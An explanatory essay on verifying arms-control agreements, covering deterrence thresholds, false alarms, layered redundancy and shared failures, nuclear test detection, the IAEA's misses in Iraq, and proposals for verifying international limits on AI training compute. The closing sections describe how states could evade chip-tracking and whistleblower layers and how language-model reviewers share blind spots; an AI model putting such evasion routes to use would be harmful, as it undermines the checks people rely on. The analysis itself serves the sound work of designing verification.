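A well-designed verification regime can therefore miss many violations and still give a government that weighs the risks and gains no reason to cheat. But some governments and groups will not be deterred this way.

Deterrence depends on how likely a leader thinks detection is, so a true chance of 90 percent will not stop a leader who is convinced that a new underground site cuts it to 10 percent. Inspectors can correct such beliefs by explaining how good their methods are, but the explanation may also help a cheater evade detection.

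Some actors may not care about the penalty. If L is zero, the threshold is 100 percent and only perfect detection deters. A dying dictator, an apocalyptic sect, or a laboratory whose staff expect their government to take the blame might be in this position.

A government may also believe that cheating would bring lasting dominance over its rivals. If it values that dominance at 99 times the loss from getting caught, deterring it requires a 99 percent chance of detection. This is a particular worry for advanced AI, though in Gan's model of an AI pause, monitoring can deter secret advances while missing 68 percent of them, which implies a required chance of only about a third.

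Avenhaus and Krieger describe a related dispute at the IAEA. Planning inspections around a single state's incentives is equivalent to planning for some overall probability of detection. But one probability cannot fit several states with different incentives, and officials tried to use one anyway. The American statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem." A probability that is high enough to deter a state with little to gain from cheating may be far too low for one that feels its survival is at stake.

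Finally, a detected violation may go unpunished. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator who expects to gain more from cheating than he loses from the consequences. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough." Roberts, in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, calls that question the fundamental one about compliance with arms control.

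Iklé (1960) considers four consequences of a detected violation. World opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may respond politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go beyond restoring it. Restoration alone is a weak threat because it only returns the violator to the rivalry it would have faced anyway, perhaps with a head start. It deters a government that values the agreement highly, but not one that expects to win an open race.

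Follow-through can be included in the threshold. If a detected violator keeps its gain whenever the other parties do nothing, cheating does not pay only when

chance of detection × chance of punishment > G/(G + L).

If 90 percent of violations are detected and half of those are punished, a cheater has a 45 percent chance of being punished. That would still deter the government in the first example, whose threshold is 20 percent, but not one whose loss equals its gain, since its threshold is 50 percent. Better sensors could raise the chance of punishment to 50 percent at most, which would not exceed the second threshold, while more reliable punishment could raise it to 90 percent.

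Inspectors who miss some violations may still deter every attempt, but if some attempts are not deterred, some violations will get through. If undeterred attempts occur in one year in a hundred and inspectors miss a tenth of them, one violation gets through every thousand years on average. That rate is enough for the strict view's argument unless such attempts become rarer or easier to detect.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

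Even inspectors who catch every violation could destroy an agreement by accusing honest parties. Suppose a regime has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent a year and any alarm ends cooperation for good. If nobody cheats, cooperation lasts 100 years on average, which is also how long humanity would last on average at a constant 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe.

Even a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year is hard to achieve. If inspectors carry out 100 independent tests a year, each test must have a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000. Avenhaus and Krieger note that medical and biological researchers set the false-alarm probability by convention, but that this is not acceptable in international safeguards, where a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides.

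False alarms also reduce the reward for honesty. Let α be the chance that a test wrongly accuses an honest party, and suppose the penalty is the same as for a real violation. Honesty then costs αL on average, and cheating does not pay only if

L > G(1 − p)/(p − α).

As α approaches p, the penalty needed to deter cheating grows without limit, because a party that expects much the same punishment whether or not it cheats loses little by cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger's games show the same effect. In one with three periods and two inspections, a party may cheat in the first period even though an inspection is certain, to avoid the false alarms it would face by staying honest. This happens only when the test can barely distinguish cheating from honesty.

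The threshold also gives inspectors some room to reduce false alarms. They can demand stronger evidence before sounding an alarm, which means catching fewer cheats, as long as detection stays high enough to deter. Suppose there is one test a year, its measurement errors follow a bell curve, and its most sensitive setting catches 90 percent of violations with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Stricter standards of evidence would give:

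| Chance of a false alarm | Violations caught | Average wait for a false alarm | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 20 years | 0.12 × the gain |
| 1% | 73% | 100 years | 0.38 × the gain |
| 0.1% | 44% | 1,000 years | 1.3 × the gain |

Every standard in the table deters a government that would lose four times what it could gain, and the strictest one raises false alarms only a fiftieth as often as the one in the first row. But the strictest standard also misses more than half of the undeterred attempts. In the invented regime from the opening section, a tenth of false alarms wreck cooperation, and a wrecked agreement and a missed violation each have a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. On those figures, the strictest standard is safer than the most sensitive one if undeterred attempts come less often than about once a century.

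### Living with frequent alarms

The early-warning systems for nuclear attack show how many false alarms a detection system can produce. Hellman cites 3,703 low-level false alerts in the United States in 1979 and the first half of 1980, or nearly seven a day. One lasted six minutes before anyone discovered the error, and some submarine-launched missiles could reach their targets in less than ten minutes. Hellman thinks a few of the alerts came within minutes of starting a nuclear war.

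These alerts concerned an attack in progress, not a treaty breach, and most were probably routine. They still show that the rule for responding to alarms can matter more than how often they occur. If the United States had retaliated automatically after any alert, it would have started a war within days. But even if only one alert in 250,000 had led to war, the risk would have been about 1 percent a year.

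A false alarm is also more dangerous at some times than others, since a mistake that officials would dismiss in a quiet year might start a war during a crisis. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collect 60 historical incidents, including the nuclear war of 1945, and identify 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start. They point out that a false alarm can make one state feel threatened while the other does not know anything is wrong.

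Baum and colleagues also write that keeping nuclear weapons ready to launch at short notice is thought to strengthen deterrence but makes an accidental launch more likely. An arms agreement involves the same trade-off, since a quick and severe response to signs of cheating discourages violations but makes each false alarm more destructive.

### Punishments that fall on the innocent

Ignoring doubtful alarms fails to deter cheating, as the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter explained with a 1984 model of a cartel. Its member firms agree to limit production to keep the price up. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and a low price could mean either that somebody cheated or that demand was weak. If the firms always blamed weak demand, each of them could cheat safely. So they agree that whenever the price drops below a set level, they will all produce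 freely for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating.

With the right price level and length of punishment, no firm cheats. Price wars still break out, but only because of weak demand. Every firm can work out that the others didn't cheat, but if they canceled the punishment for that reason, cheating would become profitable again.

Rivals who check an arms agreement through imperfect sensors are in a similar position. Suppose a violation has a 90 percent chance of triggering an alarm, and a year of honest conduct has a 1 percent chance. Cheating once brings a gain worth three years of cooperation, which the cheater keeps even if caught, and governments value future years as much as the present one. Cheating raises the chance of an alarm by 89 percentage points, so suspending cooperation for about three and a half years after an alarm is enough to deter it. If every alarm halted cooperation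 for four years, false alarms would keep an honest agreement suspended about 4 percent of the time, whereas permanent punishment would end it after a century on average.

Suppose catastrophe is impossible under cooperation and has a 1 percent chance in each year of open rivalry. If the first alarm ended cooperation forever, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be 26 percent. With four-year suspensions instead, it would be just under 4 percent.

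Short suspensions deter cheating only when the gain from it is modest. If the gain were worth 30 years of cooperation, the suspension would have to last about 50 years. If it were worth more than 89 years, no suspension would be long enough, because false alarms would end even an honest party's cooperation within about a century, and a cheater cannot lose more cooperation than an honest party would have had. Frequent false alarms therefore also limit the punishment the parties can threaten.

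Before suspending anything, the parties can also take steps that are easy to undo, such as asking for an explanation, making an extra visit or checking the evidence with an independent sensor. Some responses cannot be undone. If a country restarted its AI program because it wrongly believed its rival had broken a pause, it could stop again, but it would keep what it had learned, and the rival would have reason to catch up.

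Governments may also lack the discipline to carry out Green and Porter's punishments. If a regime deters well, cheating is rare and most alarms are false, so it will be hard to persuade a parliament to impose sanctions on a country that is probably innocent. Writing a fixed response into the treaty would help, for the same reason that fixed odds of inspection do, though a government could still refuse to follow it.

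Even milder responses let risk accumulate if false alarms continue at the same rate. Over a thousand years, the four-year suspensions in the example would create about a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. For that risk to be summable, false alarms would have to keep getting rarer, or suspensions would have to keep getting shorter or safer, without making cheating worthwhile.

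## How far redundancy can lower the failure rate

A verification regime can make both kinds of error rarer by adding layers. A satellite may photograph a plant that inspectors never visit, and an informant may report one that the satellite missed. A few layers that fail independently can keep the risk of a missed violation low for an extremely long time, but adding more layers soon stops helping if they share a weakness.

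### One more copy every year

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) asks what anything, whether a species, a civilization or the data on a hard drive, would need to last forever. Its yearly chance of survival has to rise towards 100 percent fast enough to meet the finite-sum condition. Eubanks shows that copying can achieve this. The data are kept on one drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on, each in a different place. Any drives that fail during a year are rebuilt from the survivors, so year n begins with n working copies. The data are lost only if every drive fails in the same year.

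If each drive has a chance q of failing in a year, and the drives fail independently, all n of them fail with probability qⁿ. The chance that the data last forever is then

(1 − q) × (1 − q²) × (1 − q³) × …

For drives with a 50 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that the data last forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289. Eubanks expresses this as 1.79 "years at risk", because the total risk over all time equals that of keeping the data on a single drive for 1.79 years. Most of the risk comes early. The data have a 33 percent chance of surviving the first three years, and if they do, an 88 percent chance of lasting forever. An archive that started with ten copies and added one a year would have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping its data forever.

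This works only under two conditions. First, the survival of one copy must count as the survival of the whole, which Eubanks notes is not true of an original oil painting. For detection, the equivalent is that the parties will act on an alarm from a single layer. Second, the copies must fail independently. Any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a giant comet impact, makes their eventual loss certain. Even if that chance is one in a million, the data have at most a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years, however many drives there are.

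Eubanks contrasts this strategy with that of a single intelligent system, which has no copies to fall back on and must keep getting better at predicting both its surroundings and itself. A system that can rewrite its own rules might delete the one it needs to survive, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general method can tell, for every such system, whether this will happen. An automated enforcer that learns would face the same difficulty, though Eubanks allows that engineers may still be able to prove what a particular program will do. He also proposes a fixed "complexity tax" on the survival odds of any such system, based on the chance that a random program halts. This proposal is weak because nobody would build an enforcer by choosing a program at random.

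### How often to add a layer

Detection requires adding far fewer than one layer a year. Suppose somebody attempts a violation every year, each layer independently misses one violation in ten, and one alarm is enough to detect a violation. Then k layers together miss one violation in 10ᵏ.

With log₁₀ t layers in year t, the chance of missing a violation that year is 1/t, which narrowly fails the finite-sum test because these chances add up to infinity over all years. With (1 + δ) × log₁₀ t layers, the chance is 1/t^(1+δ), which passes for any δ above zero. The regime therefore needs slightly more than one extra layer for every tenfold increase in elapsed time. The table compares adding one layer per tenfold increase with adding two.

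| Years | Layers, adding one each time | Missed violations expected | Layers, adding two each time | Missed violations expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 10–99 | 4 | 0.9% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 100–999 | 5 | 0.9% | 7 | 0.009% |
| 1,000–9,999 | 6 | 0.9% | 9 | 0.0009% |
| All later years | one more per tenfold | no limit | two more per tenfold | 0.0001% |

Adding two layers each time keeps the chance of ever missing a violation below 1 percent. Adding one each time, plus one extra layer at every tenth step, would also pass the test, with a total chance of about 10 percent. Adding exactly one each time fails the test, though the chance of a miss after a billion years, with eleven layers in place, would be only about 8 percent. If attempts came once a century instead of every year, these chances would all be about a hundred times lower.

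Eleven layers in a billion years is not many, but it is hard to believe that eleven ways of watching the same government would share no weaknesses.

### Failures that layers share

Engineers call a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. The NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, describes several ways to model such failures in a handbook on reactor risk. The simplest is the beta-factor model, which splits a component's chance of failure, Q, into two parts:

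Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures of that component alone. The second covers failures that strike every component in the group together, and β is the fraction of failures that are shared. The chance that all k layers miss a violation is then approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ᵏ.

More layers shrink the second term but leave the first one untouched. If each layer misses one violation in ten, the chance that every layer misses is:

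| Layers | No misses shared | 1% of misses shared | 5% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.10% | 0.50% |

When 5 percent of misses are shared, the total miss rate settles near 0.5 percent as layers are added. The second layer cuts the miss rate by a factor of seven, the third by more than half, and the fourth by about 13 percent. All later layers together cut it by less than 2 percent. A single layer has a miss rate of Q, and adding layers cannot bring it below βQ, so redundancy can lower the miss rate by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here.

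The model is crude. The NRC notes that reactor operators have mostly replaced it with models in which two components out of three can also fail together, though it may still be useful when there is little data, as with treaty inspection. The more detailed models also have a floor on the failure rate, as long as some fixed share of failures strikes every layer.

Components of different designs can still fail together because they may share an environment or a maintenance routine. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, despite their different drives. The NRC found no shared failures between these two types of pump from 2006 to 2020, which suggests that diversity makes them rare.

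Layers of verification can also share weaknesses. The same analysts may interpret the satellite images and the inspectors' reports, the same legislature may pay for both, and both may start from the same list of declared sites. Reactor experience is probably too encouraging a guide, because reactor equipment fails by accident, while a government that wants to cheat will look for a weakness that all the layers share.

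### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the answers against a program they already trusted.

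Twenty-three of the 27 programs succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, when about 126 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Their counts also show how much each additional program is worth. For programs picked at random, the average number of tests on which all of them fail is:

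| Programs run side by side | Joint failures per million tests | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 702 | 702 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.0002 |

A second program cut failures about 54-fold, compared with nearly 2,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. A third cut joint failures by another factor of twelve. On every test, at least one of nine programs would have given a correct answer, so the data show no lower limit on the rate of joint failure.

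A mistake in the specification could have created a floor on the failure rate that this experiment would not have revealed, because all the programs and the one used to check them followed the same requirements. Knight and Leveson thought an undetected fault common to every program was possible but very unlikely. A treaty's definition of a violation is its specification, and if the definition leaves out some way of cheating, every layer that relies on it will miss it.

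The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of zero as well as 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common ones. Working at different universities did not keep students from making the same errors. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake.

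Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works. Its proponents attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. The narrower conclusion, that programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, holds up well. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need.

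### Language models that make the same mistakes

Cost used to limit this kind of redundancy, since five versions of a program cost about five times as much as one. Language models now write programs cheaply, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with many versions again. A verification regime could likewise have several models read the same inspection records, but this would help much less if the models overlooked the same things.

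*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was nearly the same without questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the mean squared error by only 15 percent. Averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53 percent. Averaging any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 could never reduce it by more than 23 percent, which sets another floor on the error.

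Some of the correlation between forecasters' errors may be unavoidable. If every forecaster correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance, they all have the same error whether or not it happens. Inspectors judge whether a violation has already taken place, so chance causes less of their shared error, and their errors are probably less correlated than those of forecasters.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by using multiple-choice questions and measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also finds substantial correlation, which is higher between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. The last finding gives a reason to doubt that better models will make better layers. If a new generation halves each model's miss rate but doubles the fraction of misses the models share,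 the floor on the failure rate stays the same.

### Acting on one alarm or on two

Layers that make misses rarer can make false alarms more common, depending on how many must agree before the parties act. Suppose that each detector independently misses 10 percent of violations and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year. The last column below uses the invented figures from earlier, in which an undeterred attempt comes once a century, a tenth of false alarms wreck cooperation, and either a missed violation or a wrecked agreement has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

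| Detectors that must agree | Violations missed | Chance of a false alarm per year | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% | 0.010% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% | 0.015% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0.0016% |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% | 0.014% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.001% | 0.0004% |

Three detectors are more dangerous than one if the parties act on any single alarm, because the extra false alarms do more harm than the extra detections prevent. Acting only when at least two agree cuts the risk to about a sixth of a single detector's. This rule misses 28 times as many violations as acting on any alarm, but it still detects 97 percent of them, which is enough to deter almost any government that can be deterred.

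The voting rule also affects how often the regime has to add layers. If one alarm is enough to signal a violation, the eleven layers in the earlier schedule would give a false alarm about once a decade, and each new layer would make false alarms more frequent. The total risk from false alarms would then grow without limit over time, even though the total risk from missed violations would stay finite. Requiring a majority makes both errors shrink as detectors are added, but cutting misses tenfold takes about four and a half more detectors instead of one. Requiring agreement from about a third of the detectors balances the two errors, and the same reduction takes about two and a half.

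Shared failures limit how far any voting rule can lower the risk. If 5 percent of misses and 5 percent of false alarms affect every detector at once, the yearly risk in the example cannot fall below about 0.0005 percent, a twentieth of the risk with a single detector. Requiring unanimity doesn't help, because all the detectors are wrong together. A solar storm or a faulty software update could cause shared failures even in sensors that work on different principles.

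### Safeguards that add danger

In the beta-factor model, an extra layer may be useless but never increases the chance that every layer fails. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argues that an extra layer can increase that chance. He is a political scientist, not the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described the time of perils. After the September 11 attacks, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants, Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the plants less secure.

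Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, and the plane can fly on any one engine, a single engine gives a 0.1 percent chance of a crash. Two engines lower it to 0.08 percent, but three raise it to 0.12 percent and four to 0.16 percent. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis to choose two engines for its 777.

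Adding guards can add risk, as adding engines to an aircraft can, because any guard may be working for the attackers. Adding inspection teams can too, since each team might leak a host country's secrets or give it a reason to end the agreement.

Sagan's other two mechanisms depend on people knowing about the backup. One is shirking, in which each guard relaxes because others are on duty. The other is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example of overcompensation is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened two rubber seals in a booster rocket. Engineers had warned about the cold, and managers at the booster's manufacturer at first favored a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had affected both. Governments could make a similar mistake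 if they trusted satellites to make up for weaker inspections, even though a roof could hide a plant from the satellites and a locked gate could keep out the inspectors.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security falls short. If the capacity to screen recruits doesn't grow with the force, infiltrators become more common, and security rises at first but declines before it reaches its target. Shirking wastes guards and worsens the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation alone doesn't backfire, but it leaves the system vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but it can't show how strong the effects are, because Ghaffarzadegan built it from Sagan's hypotheses.

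Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes the same complaint about Sagan's figures. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn changes one assumption, so that each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. The force is then considerably more effective than in Sagan's model and never collapses. With a 5 percent reduction, it quickly approaches full effectiveness as guards are added. Nobody had published data that could show which assumption was right.

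Bunn adds that a larger force can contain its own traitors because it has enough people to require that two are always present wherever one could cause a disaster, as the rules for handling nuclear weapons already do. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers might be fatal, but one among twenty probably wouldn't be. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) similarly conclude in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that redundant components in engineered systems rarely fail independently, but that adding them generally lowers the chance of failure.

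Sagan's warning therefore seems right about careless additions but unproven as a general rule. It applies most clearly when each new layer can do harm by itself, for example when a false alarm from any one detector can end the agreement.

### Lowering the shared fraction

The best reply to both Sagan and the beta-factor model is to make the layers more different from one another. Eubanks lists physical separation and tolerance of different conditions among the ways living things achieve independence. A regime could use sensors that rely on different physical signals, run by different organizations with separate budgets, staff and software. It could also have each organization judge the evidence before learning what the others concluded.

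Once a regime has three layers, reducing the fraction of misses that all layers share is worth more than adding a fourth layer. If each layer has a 10 percent miss rate and 5 percent of misses are shared, a fourth layer lowers the total miss rate from 0.59 to 0.51 percent, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.34 percent.

Knight and Leveson doubt that separate teams will produce enough diversity by chance. They note that hardware designers study how components might fail together and then change the design. Arms inspectors could do the same by staging violations, with the consent of the country concerned, and finding out why several layers missed the same one. Bunn recommends this approach for guards, who already face mock attackers with laser weapons in tests. He warns that guard forces should not design the exercises themselves, because they are unlikely to take their own shirking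 seriously.

A single improvement in diversity lowers the floor on the failure rate but does not remove it. Suppose that undeterred attempts come once a century and all the layers together miss 0.5 percent of them because of shared weaknesses. A violation would get through every 20,000 years on average, and the chance that at least one had done so would pass 50 percent after about 14,000 years. That may be good enough for an agreement that only has to last until something better replaces it. For the risk to be summable, the shared fraction has to keep falling, and faster than 1/t. If it halved every century, the chance that a shared weakness ever let a violation through would be about 1 percent. To achieve this, people would have to find and repair half of the remaining shared weaknesses every century, including any that new technology had introduced.

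## Whether verification can keep pace with new ways to cheat

The earlier schedule, which reached only eleven detection layers in a billion years, assumed that people attempt violations at a constant rate. But technology may keep adding ways to cheat or put dangerous capabilities in more hands, and then inspectors would have to improve just to stop the risk from rising.

### The race condition

Call each way of breaking an agreement a route. Suppose the number of routes grows by a factor of 1 + g each year, while inspectors multiply the miss rate on every route by 1 − s. If all routes attract equally many attempts and a missed violation is equally dangerous on each, the yearly risk from missed violations changes every year by a factor of

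(1 + g)(1 − s).

The risk is summable only if this factor is below 1, so inspectors need s to be greater than g/(1 + g).

For example, if routes double every 20 years (about 3.5 percent growth a year), the miss rate must fall by more than 3.4 percent a year, so it must halve in less than 20 years. The table starts from the invented regime's 0.01 percent yearly risk from missed violations.

| Miss rate halves every | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
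|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.4% | virtually certain | certain |
| 25 years | 1.4% | 36% | certain |
| 20 years | 1.0% | 4.9% | certain |
| 15 years | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Inspectors who halve the miss rate every 25 years do only slightly worse over the first century than those who halve it every 15 years, but by the fifth century the difference is very large.

If the number of ways to cheat doubles every 20 years and each layer of verification independently misses one violation in ten, inspectors would have to add a layer every 66 years to hold the risk steady, or about 15 layers in a thousand years. Weaknesses shared between layers make this harder. Once extra layers no longer lower the miss rate, the risk also doubles every 20 years.

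Real routes don't count equally. One new route that nobody monitors can matter more than a hundred that inspectors cover well, because cheaters will choose it. It can also undo deterrence. But if technology reaches the ceiling that Ord considers possible, g falls to zero and any steady proportional improvement in detection is enough.

### When more people could end civilization

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2018) counted dangerous actors instead of routes. In his model, E is the number of individuals, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and P is the chance that each of them uses it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, civilization has a (1 − P)^(Ey) chance of lasting y years, and an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(E × P) years.

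For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make E far larger. As a rough proxy, he searched for scientists who published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 and found about 180,000 names with at least five papers. If each of them had a one in 100 million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization would have an even chance of lasting about 390 years.

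Those figures assume that E stays constant. If it grows continuously at a rate r, a median survival time of M years shrinks to ln(1 + rM)/r. A median of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1 percent a year, and to about 90 if it doubles every 20 years. Growth also makes safeguards less useful. Making each actor ten times less dangerous would raise the median from 600 years to 6,000 if the number of actors stayed constant, but only from about 190 years to about 410 with 1 percent growth.

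The model shows the effect of growth well, but its estimates of actual survival times deserve little trust. Publishing papers on genetics is very different from being able to end civilization, and the technique that would give these scientists that power is hypothetical. Sotos also warns that exponential growth gives nonsensical results over long periods. He assumes that every use of the technology succeeds, though he allows for defenses by reducing E by the number of actors they would stop.

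His model also shows the limits of deterrence. If one capable actor is determined to end civilization, that actor's P is 1 and civilization's survival time in the model is zero. Inspectors would then have to detect the attempt or keep the means out of that actor's reach.

### Detecting underground nuclear tests

Inspectors have spent decades trying to detect secret underground nuclear tests, mainly from the seismic waves that explosions send through the Earth. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and judged that about 180 monitoring posts could usually identify explosions of five kilotons or more, roughly a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Even with those posts, they expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from such an explosion without visiting the site.

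Within months, new American tests produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and American officials raised the figure to about 20 kilotons. Theorists also argued that a tester could muffle an explosion. Inspection now looked less reliable, though nobody had cheated. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, largely because the powers could not agree on inspections.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which seismologists could try to check from abroad. During the 1980s, the American government accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Much of the evidence came from a formula that seismologists had calibrated in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than it does at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. It took years to correct for the difference, but once seismologists did, the Soviet tests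 were consistent with the limit. In 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its planned network of 337 stations and laboratories is designed to detect an explosion of one kiloton anywhere in the world. In October 2006, the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which most estimates put below one kiloton.

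On these figures, the size of the smallest explosion that inspectors could expect to detect halved about every 11 years between 1959 and 2006. The race condition requires this kind of steady improvement, although a detection threshold is not the same as a miss rate. Seismologists had an advantage that other inspectors may lack, because the Earth's interior doesn't change in response to their methods.

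Even perfect detection of tests would not reveal every new weapon. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design in a nuclear explosion, and established nuclear powers now use computer simulations to maintain their arsenals. The test-ban treaty has also never entered into force, because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

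### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The IAEA's inspections before 1991 show how a regime can meet precise targets and still miss a large violation. Under agreements from the early 1970s, the agency checked the nuclear material that states declared. It aimed to detect if 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, went missing. If a state could use the material directly in a weapon, the agency aimed to detect the loss within about a month.

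Iraq accepted these inspections, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha. Meanwhile, thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret program to enrich uranium, partly at the same center. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere. Because the inspectors had been counting declared material, they had almost no chance of detecting material that Iraq had never declared.

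In 1992, the agency's board reaffirmed that it could demand special inspections at undeclared sites, and inspectors began collecting dust samples to check for traces of nuclear work. In May 1997, the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare much more and gives inspectors access to more places.

The protocol has worked in some cases. In 2004, soon after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. But joining is voluntary, and about 140 states had a protocol in force by the mid-2020s, more than 25 years after the board approved it. An exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

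The miss rate can therefore fall sharply after a failure, but only if someone discovers the failure, which in Iraq took a war. When inspectors report no violations, governments may be complying, or the inspectors may be looking in the wrong places.

### Proposals for verifying limits on AI

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction, have drafted a treaty to prevent its development until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could not train AI models using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and they would need approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP. The ban would cover runs a quarter the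 size of the one that produced the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Verification would rely on tracking the specialized chips that large training runs need. The coalition would find existing chips through mandatory reports, intelligence, power consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Only monitored facilities could hold more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips, but tamper-resistant features in the chips might later replace some of their visits.

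Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They acknowledge that new methods of developing AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

A RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six largely independent layers for checking how AI developers use chips:

- security features inside the chips
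- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. Governments could start using the last three soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. According to the paper, states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers may also be less independent than they look. Two of the technical layers would probably need the same kind of trusted computers to analyze their data, and a government that could frighten its engineers into silence might defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programs.

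Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They assume that algorithms may improve rapidly and that developers can train large models across many small data centers. Nobody can verify rules on data-center computing today, but they judge that five years of serious effort would make this possible. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

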